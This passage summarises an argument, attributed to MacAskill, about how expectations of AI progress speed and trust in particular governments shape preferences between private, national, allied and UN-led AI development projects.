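How much competition can be relied on depends on how fast AI is expected to progress. If progress stays gradual, rivals will remain close to the leader and regulators will have time to correct mistakes, so private companies or open global investment look better than a monopoly. If an intelligence explosion is likely, competition may produce a single winner anyway, and it makes sense to focus less on the number of projects and more on who controls the winning one.

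The choice also depends on which governments one trusts. People who trust the American government and distrust most others tend to favour a national project. MacAskill's design suits those who think allies could restrain the United States, and a UN-led project suits those who think no small group of countries has the right to decide. Anyone who expects governments to abuse whatever they control will prefer private ownership, or a ban with inspectors who have the narrowest possible powers.

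Political leaders would have to hold some of these beliefs too. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect an intelligence explosion. In that case, they would have little reason to share control of it, except to save money. He still thinks a good design is worth working out in advance, in case a sudden event changes their minds.
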